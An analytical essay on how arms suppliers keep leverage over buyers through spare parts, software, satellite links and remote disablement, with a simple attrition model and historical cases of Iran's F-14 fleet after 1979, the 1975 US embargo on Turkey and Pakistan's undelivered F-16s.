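# Supplier Leverage over Military Buyers through Spare Parts, Software and Remote Disablement

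## What a seller still controls after a weapon is delivered

In *The enshittification of American hegemony*, published in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell writes that the US government threatened in 2025 to deny Ukraine access to Starlink, a satellite internet service, to win concessions over Ukrainian minerals. Ukraine already had the terminals, but to be useful they needed the service, which was run by SpaceX, a private American company.

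Many buyers of modern military equipment depend on a supplier long after delivery. A fighter aircraft needs replacement parts, skilled mechanics and new software for decades, and some equipment needs the supplier's network every time a soldier turns it on. Sustainment means everything that keeps equipment usable after delivery, including parts, repair, software, data, training and technical advice. A supplier is whoever can grant or withhold sustainment, and a cutoff is a supplier's decision to stop some or all of it. Leverage here means the ability to change a buyer's conduct by threatening or carrying out a cutoff. A supplier that can ground a buyer's whole air force still has no leverage if the buyer would rather lose the aircraft than give way.

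Remote disablement, the subject of public debate about "kill switches", means making equipment or a service unusable without physical access, by sending a command, revoking a credential or withdrawing a connection. In most cutoffs, the supplier instead stops sending parts.

This kind of control differs from inspection, which arms exporters also practise. Officials visit a depot, count the missiles and compare serial numbers with the record of the sale. If they find that a missile is missing, or that a unit used its weapons in a way the contract forbade, their government may order a cutoff, but the inspection itself does not stop any weapon from working. A supplier that refuses to ship a part will ground the buyer's aircraft when the old part wears out, even if the supplier knows very little about how the buyer uses them.

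### Four channels of control

Spare parts and repairs are the oldest channel of supplier leverage. A supplier can halt shipments, refuse to overhaul worn components or call its technicians home, as the United States did to Iran after the 1979 revolution. The effect is slow and uneven because the buyer can draw on its stocks and then cannibalize grounded machines for working parts to keep others running.

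Software and data are a newer channel of leverage. Updates correct faults and allow an aircraft to carry new weapons, while a mission data file lets its sensors recognize radars, missiles and other emitters in a given region. If a buyer stops receiving new files, its aircraft flies as well as before but gets worse at recognizing an enemy that has changed its radars. Much of the European dispute about the F-35, an American stealth fighter, concerns this channel. One purchase can also give the seller several channels at once. According to WIRED's *The Enshittification of American Power*, by Farrell and Abraham Newman, allies that buy the F-35 also take on its communications technology, parts supply and technical support.

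A buyer may depend on a live connection that the supplier provides continuously, such as a satellite link. The supplier can cut it off or limit its speed or where it works. Examples are Starlink and Starshield, SpaceX's separate service for government users.

A military can receive an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or use a model hosted on computers the developer controls. With the weights and suitable computers, it can keep running the model after a cutoff, though it loses new versions and the developer's help, much as an aircraft's owner loses updates. Its dependence on a hosted model, which it reaches over a network, looks more like dependence on a satellite link.

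These channels differ in who controls them, how soon a cutoff noticeably reduces the buyer's military capability, whether the buyer can see the cutoff coming, and whether it can stockpile in advance. A manufacturer, for example, may be eager to ship a part but lack the licence needed to export it. A government that watches a diplomatic quarrel develop can stockpile parts, but not hours of satellite connection.

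Finally, cutoffs differ in how quickly the supplier can undo their effects. A restored link works almost at once, but an air force that has gone two years without proper maintenance and lost its trained mechanics needs time to recover after shipments resume. Reversibility often helps the supplier, because a buyer has more reason to give way if doing so will bring its capability back.

### Dependence as the cost of replacement

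The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this kind of dependence in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), with Germany's trade with the smaller countries of south-eastern Europe as a leading case. Trade strengthens a country by supplying it with goods, but Hirschman's more original point was that it also has what he called an influence effect, the power a country gains because it can interrupt trade that its partner would struggle to do without. The volume of trade is a poor guide to this power, which depends on how hard it would be for the partner to find another seller, make the goods at home or manage without them. A dominant country can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. As the economic historian Barry Eichengreen recounts, the book received almost no attention when it appeared, and the field now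 known as geoeconomics builds on it.

In the arms trade the cost of replacement varies enormously. Stimson Center's *If we don’t sell it, someone else will* (2023) borrows from the scholar Christian Catrina a list of what determines it:

- how serious a military threat the buyer perceives;
- how much it can produce for itself;
- how many suppliers it already uses;
- whether other suppliers offer something comparable that it can afford and its forces can operate;
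- how far it can maintain and repair what it has.

Many countries make rifles, but very few make advanced fighters. A buyer that switches fighters must also pay for new supply chains and maintenance, and make the new aircraft work with its older equipment. Switching can also damage relations with the original supplier, whose parts the existing fleet still needs. Buying from several countries from the start spreads the risk, but each type then needs its own training and maintenance.

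Hirschman's analysis is clearest when applied to two countries. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) traces a different sort of power to the shape of whole networks. Newcomers tend to join a network where others already are, so most traffic eventually passes through a few hubs, and any single user finds it very hard to leave. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to send each other payment instructions. A group of European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared dependence on a rival system owned by the bank later called Citibank. By 2016 SWIFT served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and had become a hub that governments could use for their own ends.

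According to Farrell and Newman, a state with authority over such a hub can gather information from what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and limit or penalize others' use of it (the chokepoint effect). These effects resemble inspection and cutoff, but a hub can offer both at once, because an operator that connects every terminal is well placed to observe and disconnect them.

Farrell and Newman's theory fits some arms relationships better than others. They exclude commodities that many sellers offer and that need no shared infrastructure. Spare parts for a fighter are closer to Hirschman's case of a single buyer who lacks a substitute, while Starlink is closer to a hub. Weapons production can also form a network. Jennifer Spindel's *Defense offsets and political leverage* examines offsets, which are a seller's promises of work or investment in the buyer's economy as part of a deal.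 Some offsets give the buyer's factories a share in making the weapon. Spindel argues that only a small group of states with advanced manufacturing can use such arrangements to hold a powerful place in the network, so shared production may not make the dependence mutual.

### When a buyer gives way

Suppose that a supplier tells a buyer to stop a bombing campaign and threatens a cutoff if it refuses. Refusal brings a risk of harm, and compliance means giving up something the buyer wants. On the simplest view the buyer gives way when

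p × C(T) > V

Here p is the chance that the supplier carries out the threat, C(T) is the harm a cutoff does within the period T that matters to the buyer, and V is the value the buyer puts on the disputed conduct. The buyer judges both C(T) and V, which must be in the same units.

The harm from a cutoff, C(T), depends heavily on T, the length of the war. Suppose an air force has a six-month stock of parts, its fleet flies normally until the stock is gone and then not at all, and each month on the ground does the buyer 10 units of harm. In a two-week war the stock outlasts the fighting, so C(T) is zero and even a certain cutoff would not change the buyer's conduct. (In practice some part will run short in the first week, so "nearly harmless" is more accurate.) In a two-year war the fleet is grounded for eighteen months and C(T) is 180. If the buyer puts the chance of a cutoff at one half,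 the expected harm is 90, and it will give up any conduct it values at less than that.

If the buyer can bring another source of parts into service after twelve months, the idle period shrinks to six months, C(T) falls to 60 and the expected harm falls to 30. This illustrates Hirschman's point that the supplier's leverage lasts only as long as it takes to replace the supplier. A satellite link with no backup has no stock to delay the harm. If losing it also does 10 units of harm a month, a cutoff does about 5 units of harm even in the two-week war, where losing parts did none. The buyer has to estimate T in advance, and a government that expects a short war will dismiss a threat that would be serious in a long one.

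The condition also assumes that a buyer who complies will not be cut off. If there is a chance q that the supplier will cut the buyer off anyway, compliance removes only part of the risk, and the condition becomes (p − q) × C(T) > V. In Programmable Mutter, Farrell complains that allies who rely on the F-35 or Starlink now depend on the goodwill of a government that no longer pretends to care about their interests. If allies come to believe this, q rises, and they have less reason to comply even though they are just as dependent.

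A supplier cannot choose p freely either, because a cutoff loses it sales, may damage an alliance, and may lead other customers who watch the episode to buy elsewhere. The more the buyer thinks a supplier has to lose, the lower its estimate of p. Buyers can start looking for alternatives before anyone carries out a threat. Farrell and Newman cite the historian Heidi Tworek on Germany's attempt to develop wireless in response to Britain's control of submarine telegraph cables. More recently, *How to Fight an Economic War* (Fishman 2026) recounts that the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney complained at Davos of great powers treating "supply chains as vulnerabilities to be exploited".

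*Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?* (Institute for Global Affairs, 2026) argues that because partners can credibly threaten to turn to other powers, Washington mostly relies on persuasion, even though research on military aid tends to find that conditions influence partners best. During the Cold War, many of the same partners had few other guarantors and risked abandonment if they refused American demands. The Stimson Center is more sceptical that another seller will always step in. It argues that if a partner could change suppliers that easily, its purchases would have given the United States little influence to lose. It adds that a sweeping embargo is more likely to drive a buyer away than a narrow suspension is.

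The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they can apply to different periods. A buyer's threat to go elsewhere puts the supplier's future sales at risk, but it gives the buyer much less leverage over support for the fleet it already owns, which may need the original supplier's parts for many years.

A formula with three quantities leaves things out. *Arms as Influence* (1994), which used data on 191 American attempts to influence arms recipients between 1950 and 1992, considered sixteen possible determinants of success, including features of the wider international setting. *Arms for influence?* (Spindel, 2023) raises a deeper difficulty, which is that major powers often fail to move their junior partners, while the junior partners often succeed in constraining them and extracting more resources. It explains this through "loyalty coercion", the idea that leverage rests on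 rhetorical and symbolic moves and not on material superiority. The condition could account for this if a junior partner lowers p by making a cutoff look like the betrayal of an ally. But p would then depend on a political argument between the two governments, and could not be determined by counting aircraft and spare parts.

### Governments and companies as suppliers

A government and a company have different reasons to cut a buyer off, and different things to lose. A government that sells arms is usually pursuing a foreign policy, and may accept lost revenue to advance it. A company answers to its owners and must honor its contracts. Its government can also forbid a shipment or press it to keep serving a customer it would rather drop.

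How far a state can direct its companies depends on its law as well as its power. Farrell and Newman found that the United States, together with its allies, could oblige SWIFT to cut others off. It could also oblige internet communications companies to hand over information, but it lacked the domestic institutions to demand that they shut other states out of the network. Farrell and Newman focus on states as the users of such power. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence more loosely, as a condition in which "an actor" can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage, which could include a company acting on its own account.

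For a foreign buyer, the distinction affects both p and q. If the company and its home government can each stop a service, the buyer faces two possible sources of a cutoff, and a concession that satisfies one may not restrain the other. A company that sells to its own government may still be able to withhold its product, but that government also makes the laws the company operates under and can respond to a cutoff with legal compulsion or by excluding it from public contracts.

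## Spare parts, maintenance and Iran after 1979

In 1981, when Iran was at war with Iraq, an Iranian trade agent wrote to the London office of Grumman, the American company that made the F-14 fighter, asking to buy parts. According to The National Interest's *The F-14 Tomcat is the Backbone of the Iranian Air Force*, the US government refused Grumman a licence to sell them, and the Navy told The New York Times that no other defense contractor would get one either. Iran was the only country besides the United States that flew the F-14, so it could not get parts from another air force. Yet Iranian F-14s flew throughout the eight-year war, and a few could probably still fly in early 2026.

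### How a fleet uses up parts

Most parts wear out roughly in proportion to use, though some, such as seals and missile batteries, also age on the shelf. Maintenance planners estimate each component's failures per thousand flying hours and multiply that rate by the hours they expect the fleet to fly. When a component fails, a mechanic fits a replacement from stock and sends the broken one to a depot, a large workshop that can rebuild it. The rebuilt component then goes back into stock.

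Expensive parts are repaired and reused, so an air force can run short of them just because repairs have slowed down. It can run short of aircraft for the same reason. The CIA's *Operational Status of Iranian Aircraft* (1984), a study based mainly on imagery, cites a source who reported that Iran needed four to six months for the periodic depot maintenance of an F-4, an older American fighter, compared with two or three before the war. If aircraft enter a depot at the same rate but stay twice as long, twice as many are there at any time.

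After a cutoff, an air force cannot replace parts that need materials, drawings or test equipment only the maker has. A local workshop may repair a radar unit but have no way to test it, so crews cannot be sure it will work in combat.

A hypothetical air force has 60 aircraft and a stock of 180 irreplaceable parts. Each aircraft needs on average 0.5 of these parts a month, so the fleet uses 30 a month and the stock lasts six months.

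After the stock of spares runs out, mechanics can keep part of the fleet flying by cannibalizing other aircraft. Suppose each aircraft they strip yields ten usable parts. A fleet of N working aircraft needs 0.5 × N parts a month, so the mechanics must strip 0.05 × N aircraft, or 5% of the fleet, each month. They strip three aircraft in the first month and fewer over time, because a smaller fleet needs fewer parts. The fleet halves about 14 months after the spares run out, which is about 20 months after the cutoff.

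Halving the flying hours halves the failures and so doubles both times. In practice the gain is smaller because aircraft also deteriorate when idle. The CIA's *Iran* (1980), a memorandum on the Iranian air force, described this as a particular problem for complicated aircraft such as the F-14. Pilots who fly less also lose skill.

Local repair works in a similar way. If f is the number of failures per aircraft per month, r the share of failures that local workshops can repair, and y the number of parts each stripped aircraft yields, then once the stock is gone

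monthly loss = f × (1 − r) / y

If workshops repair 40% of the failed parts, the monthly loss drops from 5% to 3%, and the original stock lasts ten months instead of six.

The example so far is too optimistic because it treats all parts as interchangeable. Suppose each aircraft carries one of a certain radar component, which accounts for a fifth of all failures, and only 12 of the 180 parts in stock are of this kind. The fleet uses six a month, so they run out after two months, while 120 other parts remain in stock. From then on, every failure of the component grounds an aircraft, and the fleet loses 10% a month. Cannibalization cannot make up for this shortage, because moving the component from a working aircraft to a grounded one leaves the number of working aircraft unchanged. It helps only when aircraft have failed for different reasons, so that one with a dead radar can give its engine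 parts to another.

| Invented case | Stock lasts | Monthly loss after that | Time to halve after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parts interchangeable | 6 months | 5% | 14 months |
| Half the flying hours | 12 months | 2.5% | 28 months |
| Workshops repair 40% of failures | 10 months | 3% | 23 months |
| One scarce radar component | 2 months | 10% | 7 months |

A buyer estimating how long it could hold out should therefore look at the part it will run out of first, because the total size of its stock can be misleading.

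### The break with Iran

Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi wanted a fighter that could stop Soviet MiG-25s from flying over Iran, and in 1972 he persuaded President Nixon to sell him the F-14. He eventually ordered 80. KIOS's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026) reports that Iran received 79, with ten years of spare parts, a maintenance package, long-range Phoenix missiles and pilot training. People in Washington already doubted that Iran could maintain such weapons alone. A letter in The Harvard Crimson (1976) quotes Senator Alan Cranston, who expected continued sales to require even more American advisers in Iran over the next few years.

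The 1979 revolution removed much of this help before any embargo began. The American technicians went home. In Smithsonian magazine's article *Persian Cats*, a former F-14 pilot said that many Iranian technicians left with them, and that the new regime jailed some of those who stayed and murdered several. Twenty-seven F-14 pilots also left the country that year.

*The Carter Administration*, a history from the US Institute of Peace, describes modest progress in relations with Iran's provisional government in the summer of 1979. Ayatollah Khomeini's new government saw little use for the F-14s and discussed selling them back, directly or through a third country such as Britain. In November, students seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. President Jimmy Carter imposed severe sanctions, partly to keep F-14 parts out of Iran.

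*Iran forces crippled by embargo on spares* (1980), published in The Press two days after Iraq's full invasion that September, cited defense specialists in London who believed that many F-14s were grounded. The specialists could not estimate how many of Iran's British-built Rapier and Tigercat anti-aircraft missiles still worked, because the manufacturers had also stopped supplying parts and maintenance, in line with the American boycott.

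The regime also did considerable damage to its own air force. It distrusted the service, which had been the Shah's favorite and whose officers had mostly trained with Americans. The CIA's *Iran's Air Force* (1984), a declassified intelligence assessment, estimates that the regime purged more than a third of the 400 fully qualified fighter pilots before the war.

By May 1980, when the CIA wrote its memorandum, Iran was already cannibalizing many of its F-14s, although it had bought ten years' worth of parts and the embassy seizure was only about six months past. It may have run short so quickly partly because some parts had never arrived. The Los Angeles Times' *Offering Arms for Hostages*, an insider's account, mentions aircraft parts and other equipment that the Shah's government had ordered and that were still in American warehouses. A large stock can also lack a few essential items, as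 in the invented example. In addition, Iran had lost many of the people who knew how to find a fault and fit the right part.

The CIA forecast that, at the current rate of deterioration, few if any F-14s would be airworthy after the end of 1980. It doubted that Iran's air force could fight any plausible enemy intensively for more than a few days.

Both forecasts were wrong. When fighting with Iraq broke out in September, the regime released pilots from prison and returned them to flying duty. Smithsonian magazine reports that Iran had a dozen or so F-14s back in service within days of the first clashes, and that F-14s were shooting down Iraqi aircraft before the full invasion. Iran did this without American help. If it had run out of an essential part, renewed government attention alone could not have restored the aircraft in a few days, so neglect and purges must have caused part of the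 earlier decline.

### Embargo, purges and combat

The best figures for separating these causes come from the CIA's September 1984 assessment of Iran's three main fighter types, all American.

| | F-4 | F-5 | F-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held, September 1980 | 195 | 175 | 76 |
| Operational, September 1980 | 98 | 105 | 30 |
| Wartime losses | 100 | 90 | 6 |
| Held, July 1984 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| Operational, July 1984 | 35 | 20 | 15 |

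These figures are estimates. The CIA claimed that its F-4 and F-5 counts were accurate to within about ten aircraft. The figure of 30 operational F-14s in 1980 comes from an assumed readiness rate of 40%. The 1984 figure is a range of 10 to 15 elsewhere in the assessment.

Combat was the main reason the F-4 and F-5 fleets shrank, with each losing about half its aircraft in the war. Iran lost only six F-14s, but the number it could use fell from 30 to 15. Even if all six had been in working order, another nine went out of service while still in Iranian hands. A further 46 were out of action before the war began. Some of those would have been grounded under the Shah too, because no air force keeps every aircraft ready and the F-14 needed a great deal of maintenance.

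There is good evidence that parts shortages were much of the problem. The CIA found shortages of everything from tires to advanced electronics, and the most critical were in avionics, engine components, flight controls and radar. Iran could buy tires and seats fairly easily, and some electronics at inflated prices, but F-14 parts were "almost impossible" to obtain because only the United States had them.

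Iran's transport aircraft support the same conclusion. They belonged to the same air force as the fighters and were under the same embargo, but the CIA's imagery study found most of them still serviceable at the end of 1983, including 12 Boeing 747s and eight 707s. Airlines all over the world flew these types, and Iran could buy parts for them by changing an aircraft's registration from military to civilian. The comparison is imperfect because the transports saw much less combat.

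The difficulty of finding parts doesn't fully explain why so few of Iran's F-5s were operational. In 1980 the CIA thought the F-5's parts problems were milder than the F-4's. But by 1984 only a quarter of the surviving F-5s were operational, against 44% of the F-4s and 21% of the F-14s.

Smithsonian magazine, relying heavily on the testimony of Iranian pilots, rejects the usual explanation of a spare parts shortage and instead blames intensive flying and a lack of qualified mechanics. It also gives much higher figures, with 40 operational F-14s in 1984 and 25 in 1986.

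Part of the gap may come from what each source counted. The imagery study treated an aircraft as operational if it could fly. It assumed that aircraft hidden in shelters with no activity around them could not, so it may have missed some. The September assessment used a stricter test. It estimated 65 to 80 fighters of all types, and noted that the total could be as high as 120 but that many of the extra aircraft lacked the equipment or weapons for combat. Farzin Nadimi of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy told KIOS that Iran kept 20 to 30 F-14s operational during the war, which falls between the two accounts.

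The disagreement about mechanics is partly about terminology, because a shortage of mechanics was also a sustainment problem. In 1984 some 120 foreign technicians, many of them Filipino or Korean, performed or supervised Iran's most difficult maintenance. They replaced Americans who had left and Iranians who had fled or whom the regime had driven out. The CIA also reported sabotage, which more spare parts would not have prevented. It said that ground crews, who had been feuding with the pilots since before the revolution, had sabotaged aircraft, causing an F-5 to crash and several F-14s to make emergency landings.

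The CIA believed that the first two years of war killed at least another third of the original 400 pilots. Fewer than 150 fully qualified pilots remained in 1984, though this was still more than one for every operational fighter. The purges and deaths therefore reduced the force's skill more than the number of aircraft it could fly.

The embargo hurt Iran most by limiting its ability to replace lost aircraft. Iraq could have shot down Iranian F-4s even without an embargo, but Iran could then have bought replacements from the United States. Instead, it sought fighters from Libya and China, and the deals fell through. The CIA judged that even with a willing seller, Iran would need at least three to five years to field an effective air force, because its pilots, mechanics and spare parts were all suited to American aircraft. Iran faced the difficulty of replacing a supplier that Hirschman described,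 for a whole air force and during a war.

### How Iran kept its aircraft flying

According to CIA figures, the number of operational F-14s fell by about 1.5% a month between September 1980 and July 1984, including war losses. That decline was slower than the invented fleet's and slower than the CIA had expected.

One reason is that Iran rationed its flying. Before the war, its F-4s and F-5s flew perhaps 10 to 20% as much as they had under the Shah, partly because commanders feared using up spare parts too fast. If failures fell in proportion, the same stock would last five to ten times as long. During the war, Iran kept its F-14s mainly for defending important sites, above all the oil terminal at Khark Island. According to Smithsonian magazine, one or two F-14s could make an Iraqi formation drop its bombs early or turn back. The F-14s could therefore be useful while firing very little.

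Iran also relied heavily on cannibalization, and Nadimi says that it stripped many of its F-14s for parts. The CIA's imagery study found that the number of operational aircraft rose slightly in the second half of 1983. The agency's analysts were not sure why, but guessed that Iran had organized its cannibalization better or was flying more aircraft with some systems broken. Iran parked some of the stripped airframes near runways, probably to make them look operational. By the summer of 1984, according to the September assessment, it had used nearly all the spare parts on the cannibalized aircraft.

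Iran used brokers and front companies to smuggle in some of the parts it could not strip from other equipment or repair. The CIA noted that Iran ordered many parts by contacting firms listed in a Swiss defense publication. In 1985 US authorities arrested eight people over allegations that F-14 parts had been stolen from the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk and sent to Iran.

Local manufacture was slower to help. In 1984 the state-owned Iran Aircraft Industries was trying to make engine parts for the F-4, with Swiss and Filipino help but little success. Results improved over the following decades, but the work was extremely laborious. StrategyPage's *The Iranian Air Force Abides* (2015) reports an Iranian announcement that making two French-built Mirage F1 fighters airworthy again had taken 45,000 hours of labor, about eleven years' work by one person per aircraft. These Mirages had come from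 Iraq in 1991 without spare parts, so they are an extreme case. Iran also had some foreign help with its F-14s. StrategyPage's *Iranian F-14s Fly Again* (2008) mentions custom-made parts and refurbishment from Russia.

Missiles also ran short, though the figures for them are particularly unreliable. Smithsonian magazine says that Iran ordered 633 Phoenix missiles and had received 284 by late 1978, ten of them for training. The Space Review's *The last days of the Persian Cats* puts the order at 714. *Fact*, another article in The National Interest, says Iran ordered 284, possibly confusing orders with deliveries. In 1984 the CIA estimated that 100 remained, few of them in working order. Poor storage had damaged some, the coolant they needed was scarce, and Iranian technicians could not repair the guidance units. According to Smithsonian magazine, a lack of batteries had stopped Iran from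 using the Phoenix at all by 1986. The F-14 could still fly and fight without the Phoenix, but the Shah had bought the aircraft largely for that missile.

Sources also disagree about how much the surviving aircraft achieved. The Space Review reports an Iranian claim that F-14s destroyed at least 160 Iraqi aircraft, 55 of them confirmed, while StrategyPage gives a figure of over 80. According to Smithsonian magazine, a reliable total is impossible because people tampered with the air force's records during and after the war for political, religious and personal reasons. A high total would not by itself show that the aircraft had much effect on the war. The CIA judged in 1984 that the Iranian air force had never been a significant factor, and by then Iraq could hit ships and cities with little interference.

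### The supplier breaks its own embargo

In 1985 and 1986 Iran obtained American weapons from the US government. Officials in President Ronald Reagan's administration wanted militants allied with Iran to release the Americans they were holding in Lebanon. The first shipments went through Israel. In January 1986 Reagan signed a secret order allowing the CIA to transfer arms directly from American stocks, and his administration did not promptly inform Congress. Officials then used profits from the sales to fund the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. The sales and the funding became known as the Iran-Contra affair.

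In the Iran-Contra affair, Iran received mostly TOW anti-tank missiles and parts for its HAWK anti-aircraft missiles. These were valuable in a land war and for defending cities and bases, but they did not relieve the air force's shortage of parts that only the United States could supply. The shipments were brief and ended when the press exposed the affair in late 1986.

During the Iran-Contra affair, the United States relaxed its own embargo because it wanted Iran to use its influence over the kidnappers of Americans in Lebanon. The kidnappers released a few hostages, but militants there seized others. Trading weapons for hostages gave Iran's allies a reason to keep taking Americans, since Iran could use them to obtain weapons that the embargo had made scarce. The trade also gave Iran reason to believe that Washington's refusal to sell was negotiable.

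### Parts trafficking and the end of the fleet

American prosecutors kept pursuing smugglers long after the war. In 1998 an Iranian-born US citizen pleaded guilty to trying to send F-14 parts to Iran, and a court sentenced him to five years in prison and fined him $125,000. KIOS reports more arrests in the following decades.

The US Navy retired its F-14s in 2006. Normally it would have stored them in the Arizona desert for possible reuse, but the Pentagon had them torn apart because each contained a complete set of the parts Iran could not make. Even a few of those parts could have let Iran fly several of its grounded fighters again. According to 19FortyFive, the Pentagon paid a contractor at least $900,000 for the work and tightened its rules on selling surplus equipment after investigations found gaps through which parts might reach Iran.

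Estimates of how many F-14s Iran still had vary widely. The Aviationist's *Israeli Air Force Strikes Iranian F-14 Tomcat Fleet at Isfahan Air Base* (2026) puts the remaining fleet at no more than 30 airframes, though it also cites a 2018 estimate of around two dozen fully combat-ready F-14s and 16 more partly ready. Trench Art counted roughly four dozen survivors in June 2025, only a dozen of them usually active. Tom Cooper, an Austrian aviation analyst who has written several books on these aircraft, believes about ten were operational when war broke out in 2026. Some carried locally made radar equipment and the Fakour-90, an Iranian missile based on the Phoenix.

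Israel struck at least five F-14s in June 2025, two of which had not moved for years. On 8 March 2026 it announced that it had hit the F-14s at Isfahan, their main base. TWZ's *Iranian F-14 Tomcats Meet Their Doom In Israeli Airstrikes* (2026) identifies two destroyed F-14s and probably a third in satellite images, but says nobody knows whether they could fly. The Space Review counts at least eight. Cooper says some of the destroyed targets were wooden decoys that had stood in the same places for years. By the time of the 2026 strike, the embargo had failed to ground the fleet completely in more than 46 years.

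### Whether Iran changed its policy

In mid-October 1980, according to the insider's account in the Los Angeles Times, Carter approved a message offering Iran about $150 million in aircraft parts and other equipment that the Shah had ordered, if Iran freed the embassy hostages. Iraq had invaded three weeks earlier, so Iran had probably rarely needed the parts more, but it never acknowledged the offer. In early January 1981, a commentator on Tehran radio called the story that Iran had accepted such a trade one of America's "false rumors and lies", according to *Iran Hostage Crisis Chronology of Events January 1-25, 1981*.

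The Los Angeles Times' *Carter's Rejection of Hostage Deal Told* describes a proposal by an Iranian-born arms broker in New York to trade up to $10 million in parts for the hostages. The Carter administration dropped it because officials believed the broker did not have the backing of Iran's president.

Iran released the hostages in January 1981 under a settlement about money and legal claims. Khomeini's main conditions, set out on 12 September 1980, before Iraq's full invasion, concerned the Shah's wealth, American claims and Iran's frozen assets. Tehran radio said the United States owed Iran $9 billion before interest, 60 times the value of the equipment Carter was offering. Economic pressure as a whole may well have helped bring Iran to a settlement, and the war may have too, but it is much harder to argue that spare parts did.

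The harm was great but produced little leverage, partly because the regime did not value its air force as the Shah had. In 1981 and again in 1983 it arrested air force officers for plotting to bomb Khomeini's home. For a time it barred fighters on defensive patrols from coming within 65 kilometers of major cities, because it feared a coup. A government in that position loses something when its aircraft cannot fly, but it also has less to fear from its pilots. The harm C(T) in the condition for giving way was therefore smaller to the clerics than it would have looked to an air force planner in Washington. The value V of defying the United States was also very high for a government that had come to power in a revolution against an American ally.

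The embargo limited what Iran could do. In early 1984 its air force stepped up raids into Iraq, lost more aircraft over the next two months, and halted the missions. That June, Iran quickly accepted a UN-sponsored truce on attacks against population centers, which the CIA took as further evidence that it hoped to save its remaining aircraft. The truce is the closest the record comes to showing a change in Iran's conduct. But Iran accepted it because it was weak in the air, not in exchange for American parts, and kept fighting until 1988.

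A more lasting change was in the weapons Iran developed. Nadimi told KIOS that Iran's campaign to copy American parts, which it called a "self-sufficiency jihad", also helped spur its ballistic missile and drone programs.

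## Whether supply cutoffs changed what buyers did

Iran's new rulers already regarded the United States as an enemy, so they had little desire for good relations that an American embargo could exploit. A supplier might expect more influence over a buyer that wants to remain its ally. Turkey was such a buyer in 1975, when the US Congress stopped all military sales and aid to it. Turkey belonged to NATO and got 90% of its military equipment from the United States.

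### Turkey and the Cyprus embargo

In July 1974 Greece's military government backed a coup in Cyprus, hoping to unite the island with Greece. Turkey invaded, and within a month it held about 40% of the island. Many members of Congress thought Turkey had broken an American law that restricted US-supplied weapons to self-defense. President Gerald Ford's administration opposed a cutoff. According to the OSD Historical Office's *The Cyprus Crisis and Discord along NATO’s Southern Flank*, an official Pentagon history, Turkey hosted 26 surveillance stations that tracked Soviet missile tests and ships. Congress ordered a cutoff anyway, to begin on 5 February 1975 unless Ford could show considerable progress toward a settlement in Cyprus.

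Supporters of the embargo wanted Turkey to withdraw from Cyprus. Later, some senators said they would publicly accept a legal way to sell Turkey spare parts if it made smaller concessions, such as letting Greek refugees return. Turkey refused these too.

The Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that, under the embargo, Turkey's air force would no longer be able to fight effectively after about six months and its navy would be badly degraded after nine. It expected the army to keep its units operational for up to a year, with some loss of capability. Pentagon officials presented these forecasts to Congress while arguing against the embargo, so they had a reason to stress the damage. The forecasts are hard to check because Congress eased the embargo after eight months.

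Some evidence suggests that Turkey faced real shortages. Yetkin (2018), in *Turkey's test on technology*, recalls that Turkey had to ask Libya for tires for its F-104 fighters. *The Political Dilemma of the UK in Arms Supply to Turkey*, a study of British diplomatic correspondence, concludes that Turkey struggled to replace American supplies and that Britain found it hard to decide whether to sell arms to Turkey. The embargo also held back 24 F-4 fighters that Turkey was already paying to buy and store.

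On 24 July 1975 the House of Representatives narrowly rejected a bill to lift part of the embargo. Turkey immediately declared its defense agreement with the United States void and suspended American operations at four major intelligence sites. It kept the Incirlik air base open, but only for NATO work. Time's *Eyeless in Ankara* described the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev embracing the Turkish prime minister amid hints of an arms deal.

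According to the Pentagon history, by August 1976 the United States had lost more than 80% of the information it used to collect from sites in Turkey. This loss reduced its total information on Soviet missile tests by 15% and its information on Soviet forces around the Black Sea by half.

In October 1975 the House voted to ease the embargo because enough members had concluded that it would not change Turkey's behavior. The new law released the F-4s and allowed commercial purchases, but Turkey kept the American sites closed. In March 1976 the two governments signed an agreement promising Turkey $1 billion over four years, but Congress adjourned without approving it. When Congress ended the embargo in 1978, Turkish troops were still in Cyprus, and they remain there today.

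Turkey depended on American arms about as heavily as a buyer can, yet it gave up nothing in Cyprus. It had two advantages that the simple condition for giving way leaves out. First, it could harm the United States in return. James Schlesinger, Ford's defense secretary, complained in October 1975 that the Turks had learned "their blackmail power over U.S. facilities". Second, it could see that the president wanted the embargo to end, and a buyer that expects a short cutoff will count only the harm it suffers before supplies resume.

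The embargo also gave Turkey a reason to make its own weapons. *The U.S. Arms Embargo of 1975–1978*, a thesis in the US Defense Department's technical library, concludes that the embargo caused problems at the time but eventually helped Turkey depend less on other countries.

### Pakistan's undelivered F-16s

Congress wrote the threat to cut off Pakistan into law five years before a president carried it out. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 barred American aid and government arms sales to Pakistan unless the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its acquiring one. Presidents Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush kept certifying while they needed Pakistan's help to arm the Afghans fighting Soviet troops. The Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan in 1989, and Bush declined to certify in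 October 1990.

The US cutoff did more to stop Pakistan's air force from growing than to ground it. Pakistan already had about 40 F-16 fighters and had ordered 71 more, paying about $658 million toward the order. The manufacturer had built 28 of the new aircraft, which the United States stored in the Arizona desert. For a time, Pakistan could still buy some spare parts for its existing fighters, because the Bush administration read the law as covering government sales but not commercial ones and continued to license some of the latter.

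Pakistan did not dismantle its nuclear program, though it reportedly stopped producing weapon-grade uranium for part of the 1990s, which would be a real concession. In May 1998 it tested nuclear devices, two weeks after India did. That December the United States agreed to repay $324.6 million in cash and make up most of the rest in wheat and other goods. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States needed Pakistan again and lifted its sanctions, and in 2006 it agreed to sell Pakistan new F-16s.

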